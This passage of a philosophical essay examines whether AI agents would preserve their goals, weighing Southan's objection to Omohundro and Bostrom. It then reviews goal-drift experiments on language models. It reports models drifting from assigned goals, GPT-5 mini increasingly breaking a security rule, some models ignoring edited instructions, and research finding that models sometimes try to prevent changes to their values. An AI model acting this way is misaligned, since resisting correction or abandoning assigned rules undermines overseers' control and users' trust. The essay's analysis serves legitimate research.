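A commenter in the same discussion asked about Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. The commenter argued that Ronya should have foreseen that she would fail once if she dropped the goal and never if she kept it. Southan answered that she wouldn't fail either way, because eating cake was no longer her goal on Tuesday, but added that cake wasn't the best case.

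The commenter judges Tuesday by the goal Ronya has on Monday, while Southan counts only failures to achieve a goal she has at the time. If we judged each of the earlier agent's futures by the aim it had in that future, and counted units of E and F equally, it would get 100 by keeping its aim and 500 by switching to F, so it would choose to switch. Another commenter found such agents strange because they would want to change immediately to goals that were very easy to achieve.

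Southan doesn't claim that agents think like this. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually a good way of achieving it, and says only that abandoning it isn't instrumentally irrational. This leaves two separate claims:

- An agent will act now to prevent a later change to its aims.
- An agent that changed its aims would be irrational.

Omohundro and Bostrom mainly need the first claim. If an agent chooses whatever it expects to produce the most E, it will try to prevent the replacement, whether or not failing to try would violate any rule of rationality. Bostrom says that by "intelligence" he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He leaves open whether a highly intelligent agent would be rational in any richer sense.

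The objection does show that we can't infer that an agent will protect its aims just by assuming it is rational. We also have to know how it evaluates its future. One commenter thought AI systems would probably judge their futures by their present values, partly because humans roughly do. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that the original argument was supposed to cover any superintelligence, however unlike us.

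The disagreement also depends on what a goal is. Southan defines it as an end that an agent *intends* to bring about. A commenter objected that a goal is hardly a goal unless it has the functional properties of a desire, and that if it does, whatever makes the agent pursue the goal would also stop it from deciding to give it up. People can give up an intention by deciding to, but they can't stop wanting something in the same way. If the agent only intends E, it could likewise drop E by deciding to. If E is a final desire, the agent has to take some further step to get rid of it, such as rewriting its own code, and its desire for E counts against doing that.

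### Keeping an aim because it is settled

Bratman described a disposition not to reconsider what one has decided. Once Maya has decided to take the bus, this disposition can keep her to her plan, even if she has no belief that sticking to it will help her get what she wants.

The agent that protects E does need to believe that keeping its aim makes E more likely. If it stops believing this, its instrumental desire to keep the aim should lapse, as Maya's desire for the bus would if the visit were cancelled. The two kinds of stability therefore lead to different predictions.

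| Situation | The agent keeps E as a means to E | The agent keeps E because it is settled on E |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that dropping E would produce more E | It drops E | It keeps E unless the news makes it reconsider |
| Someone offers to replace E with F | It refuses, unless it would gain enough E in return | It tends to refuse without weighing the offer |
| It can cheaply prevent later changes | It does so if the risk is large enough | Being settled alone gives it no push to do so |
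| It starts a long, distracting task | It leaves itself a reminder if it expects to lose track | It carries on by default unless it loses track |

Most real agents would probably combine the two. An intention also makes people look for means, so if Maya has decided to take the bus and expects to forget, she may write herself a note. But she writes it because she has noticed a threat to her plan. If she hadn't noticed one, her disposition not to reconsider could still keep her from switching to the train.

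Losing track of an aim is also different from changing one's mind about it. A person who forgets her plan to take the bus hasn't reconsidered it. Even a very strong disposition not to reconsider wouldn't help her, because she no longer has the plan in mind.

### Language models under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulation in which language models manage a stock portfolio. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Investments that served one goal worked against the other. The main drift score compares how the model invests with and without pressure to depart from its goal. If it puts 80% of its budget into stocks that serve its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score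 is 0.2.

In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini traded for 30 steps while receiving news and emails that favoured the goal they had not been assigned. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a simple instruction to minimise emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

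In another experiment, the models had to make profits as a step toward reducing emissions, then switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This tested whether an agent drops a means when it has served its purpose. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, after which the researchers measured drift over 10 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, including runs with added pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

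Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which a system permanently adopts an instrumental goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift in general as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the main goal. For example, an agent that checks answers for a group may insist on certainty at the expense of the overall task. This looks like the stray desire for a means that Cox said nobody had observed.

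But the models may just have been repeating themselves. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of those replies. They concluded that models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant. If they are right, a model that keeps its old stocks is more like a rat pressing a lever out of habit than an agent that still wants profits.

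### Inherited drift and learned values

Newer models resisted the same pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models or model versions, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed essentially no drift over 30 steps with the profit goal. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal over the next 10 steps. On a simpler task, sorting a queue of patients in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from inherited drift.

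Menon and colleagues also changed models' goals directly. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they edited its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched.

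Menon and colleagues suggest that the models that carried on may not have noticed the edit, so carrying on may not show that they were protecting their goal. The models that switched may not have given up a final goal. If a model's more basic aim is to follow its instructions, maximising profits was only a subgoal, and Bostrom expects agents to change subgoals freely.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that models have more basic values of this kind. They gave three models a rule to follow across 12 coding tasks in a row and added code comments that argued against it. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to favour speed over a security check, the model broke it more and more often, and in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security, comments urging efficiency had little effect.

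Another model checked only for violations that GPT-5 mini had explicitly planned and found the same rise from 0% to 100%, so GPT-5 mini hadn't simply lost track of the rule about speed. Its behavior is closer to giving in to temptation, or to one desire gradually outweighing another. This is evidence against a strong disposition to keep an assigned rule, but GPT-5 mini could still be very stable in the values it learned in training.

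### Can these experiments separate the two kinds of stability?

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) seems to isolate commitment more directly. Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games that keeps its plan in an external store, much like the store of intentions in a belief-desire-intention program. The agent never abandoned its plan when the store was on, but switching the store off raised the abandonment score from 0.00 to 1.00.

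This comparison shows that a stored plan can guide behaviour, but not that an agent resists reconsidering a plan it has adopted. With the store off, the software worked out in the background what the full system would have planned, and counted departures from that plan. The agent never saw the plan, so it couldn't abandon it. The comparison also used only one game and three runs per condition, and one of the runs with the store off gave no score. The agent didn't complete a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

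Other failures over long tasks fit neither kind of stability. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs of over 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model running out of room for earlier text. A model in such a loop doesn't seem to have found a better aim or reconsidered its old one.

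In the stock-trading experiments, a model that sticks to its goal may just be obeying an instruction still in its context. It needn't believe that keeping the goal is useful, or be settled on the goal from one step to the next. The researchers also didn't give the models a way to prevent later changes to their goals. Arike and colleagues cite more relevant evidence from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who found that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without a prompt telling them to. Omohundro's argument predicts such attempts, but a disposition not to reconsider wouldn't produce them by itself.

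Researchers could look for the other kind of stability by letting a model choose between two goals it rates equally, then telling it that another system will achieve the chosen goal whether or not the model continues. The model would then have no reason to keep the goal as a means. If it still continued more often than a model that had seen the same information but never chosen, having chosen would be affecting its behavior.
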